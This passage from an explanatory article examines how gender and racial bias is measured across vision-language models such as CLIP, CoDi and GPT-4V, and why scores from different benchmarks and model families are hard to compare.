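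The missing column matters because real generators usually combine a biased encoder with unbalanced pictures. If unbalanced pictures with a neutral embedding gave 90% women for "nurse", the training data would be the main cause, and correcting the encoder would remove only a small part of the bias. The same design would work for image-to-text models. Ramos and colleagues varied the encoder and kept the data fixed. The natural next step is to keep one encoder and vary the gender balance of the data used to train the connector.

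CLIP's bias can also reach a generator that contains no part of CLIP, if its developer uses CLIPScore to choose between versions. An audit of the generator's components would miss this influence. Kuchlous and colleagues found that photographs of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than those of female ones on CLIP's similarity to the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a gender-balanced one.

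### One model in four modes

Comparing outputs across families is a separate problem because the scores may not measure the same thing. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* tries to solve this by using the same 1,016 scenes for text-to-text, image-to-text, text-to-image and image-to-image tests. Each scene shows or describes someone doing a job, but the pictures use a humanoid robot instead of a person to avoid giving clues to gender, race or age. Models that write text have to name an attribute of the subject, such as gender, or answer "no preference". Models that produce images have to draw a human doing the same job, and BLIP-2 labels the result.

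CoDi, a model that takes in and produces both text and images, was the only one tested in all four modes. The percentages below leave out answers of "no preference" and pictures without a clear gender.

| Input and output | Men | Order of racial groups, most common first |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 79% | – |
| Image to text | 80% | African American, Caucasian, Asian |
| Text to image | 93% | Caucasian, African American, Asian |
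| Image to image | 87% | Caucasian, African American, Asian |

CoDi favoured men in every mode, but its racial bias changed direction between text and images. It mostly chose African American people in its text answers, but drew 777 Caucasian and 150 African American people from the text prompts. The unified models in the previous section also had different bias profiles when interpreting and generating images.

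The size of the bias is harder to compare because a generator can't draw "no preference". For two groups, the study's neutrality score is

neutrality = (smaller count + number of "no preference" answers) / (larger count + total number of questions)

A text model scores 1 for neutrality if it always answers "no preference", but only 50/150 = 0.33 if it answers "male" and "female" 50 times each in 100 questions. An image generator that always drew a recognisable man or woman could score no higher than 0.33, even if it drew equal numbers of each. The study therefore reports counts for the pictures, none of which is equivalent to a text model's neutrality of 0.9.

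Even the direction of a measured bias can be unreliable when a model rarely expresses a preference. GPT-4V strongly favoured men when the prompt gave only the profession, and favoured women equally strongly when the prompt also described the action. In both cases it answered "no preference" about 95% of the time, so each result is based on fewer than 50 answers.

### When the background changes the score

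Using the same photographs for two families doesn't make their scores comparable. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four widely used sets of photographs in which men and women appear with different objects and in different places. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, and one given only the background was right 58% to 66% of the time.

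They then hid some objects in the photographs, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness, all without changing the person's apparent gender, and measured bias again. For CLIP models, they measured bias with MaxSkew. For image-to-text models, they asked questions such as whether the person is selfish, and compared how often the model answered "yes" for men and women.

Hiding 10% of the objects changed the bias score by an average of 16.6% for one CLIP model and 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. Slightly blurring the background replaced nine of SigLIP's top ten results for "an unkind person". Changing the brightness, the feature least related to gender, usually had little effect, which makes it less likely that the models were reacting to just any alteration.

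Across the mildest changes, scores moved by up to 175% in image-to-text models and 43% in CLIP models. This doesn't mean image-to-text models are four times as sensitive, because the percentages depend heavily on how close the original score was to zero. A gap in "yes" answers that grows from 1 to 2 percentage points rises by 100%, while a MaxSkew that grows by the same 0.01, from 0.20 to 0.21, rises by only 5%.

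The changes also altered which models appeared least biased. On one dataset, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased image-to-text model to the second most biased. If hiding a few objects can reorder models within a family, the same photographs can't support a ranking across families.

Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a score changes under such tests. They also suggest combining bias and sensitivity into one number:

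β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

where Δ is the average relative change and α is a weight. They consider a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. The formula agrees only if α is greater than 2, so the choice of weight decides the winner. Reporting the two numbers separately is clearer.

Counterfactual pairs, such as those in GenderBias-VL, reduce the problem because most of the scene stays the same. The editing model can still introduce its own stereotypes, for example by changing the clothes along with the face.

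### Comparisons that survive

Some results carry over. An association score for an encoder is good evidence about bias in search results that use the same embeddings without further training. Developers can also compare encoders inside one fixed system, as long as they measure bias in the system's output. Across families, the most defensible comparison is whether one specific association has the same direction when tested with the same occupations and group definitions.

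Such a comparison needs a baseline for each model. A generator that draws mostly men for every prompt may still associate nursing with women. With invented numbers, a matched test might give these results:

| Output | Women for "nurse" | Women for "person" | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's top search results | 70% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Text answers | 80% | 40% | 1.79 |
| Generated pictures | 95% | 30% | 3.79 |

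The log odds ratio is positive in all three rows, so all three models associate nurses with women. But the ratios don't show that the generator has the strongest association, because the first depends on how many search results the researcher counts, the second on how the model picks its words, and the third on the guidance scale. Changing any of these settings could change the order of the ratios even if the models' weights stayed the same.
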